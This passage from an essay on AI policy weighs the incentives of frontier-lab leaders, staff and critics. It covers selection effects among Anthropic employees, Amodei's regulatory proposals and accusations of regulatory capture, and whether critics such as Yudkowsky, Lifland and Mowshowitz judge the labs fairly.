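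Selection can't fully explain the views of laboratory staff, since Carlsmith joined Anthropic while giving a double-digit chance of disaster, and two employees publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed. But people who think it is always wrong to work at a frontier laboratory won't work at one, so even a large number of staff signatures is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Employees' shares add to this problem, as Carlsmith admitted about his own.

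Fear of regulation fits the September dates quite well. On September 3, lawmakers behind the strongest state laws called the recent break-ins "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Sanders promised his bill on September 9, and Amodei's essay appeared on September 12. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by the time of Amodei's second essay, control in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

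Amodei's requests fit this explanation less well. A company that wanted to avoid strict rules would normally ask for a weak federal law that overrode state laws. Amodei wants most federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules. He would also let the government block a dangerous model, including one used only inside a company.

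Some big companies welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, accused Amodei of proposing such rules. The site paraphrased him as saying that the established laboratories would write the rules and then "close the club behind them". Rules for frontier models wouldn't affect most start-ups, but they could stop a start-up from becoming a frontier laboratory. A law that exempted small developers until they reached a high threshold would reduce this danger but not remove it.

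Anthropic accepted months of delay to Mythos, and OpenAI withdrew a product it had expected to sell, but by early December neither had given up its place among the leading companies for safety. Amodei could defend staying near the front by saying that a careful company has more influence there. Staying there also earns more money, so we can't tell from his conduct which reason matters more to him. Sincere belief would be easier to separate from commercial interest if safety required a company to give up its leading place.

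### The critics' incentives

Critics also have something to gain. Le Pogam runs an AI company and may prefer light regulation. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which would benefit if the United States ended its limits on chip exports. Alberto sells subscriptions to his commentary, and Sanders can win votes by attacking powerful companies. Groups that campaign for restraint need donors, who may give more when the danger seems greater. Most of these rewards are far smaller than a large stake in Anthropic, but people also care about attention and having been right.

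Selection has the opposite effect on campaign groups. If one recruited half of the pessimists and a tenth of the optimists from the same 1,000 researchers, its average estimate of the risk would be about 34%, compared with 11% at the laboratory. Recruitment would have created this gap, but the two groups could argue about it for years. A person who left the campaign because its estimates seemed too high would widen the gap, as Coxon's departure from Anthropic did.

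Critics may also remember their own record too kindly. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise, Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever trusted it. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader asked for better evidence that Yudkowsky had never trusted it, citing hindsight bias and selective reporting. The reader was arguing with another commenter who remembered Yudkowsky's past remarks, and came to think that the two of them nearly agreed. The request was still fair, because critics gain credit for having seen through a company from the start, and a statement made at the time is better evidence of that than a later recollection.

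One test of critics is whether they give credit when a company does something they want. Lifland called Anthropic's second set of proposals a step in the right direction, supported several of them and published estimates that others can check. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Both still want much more than Amodei has offered. Häggström's passage about the car gives Anthropic almost no credit, which is consistent with his belief that slowing down won't help if everyone still goes over the edge.
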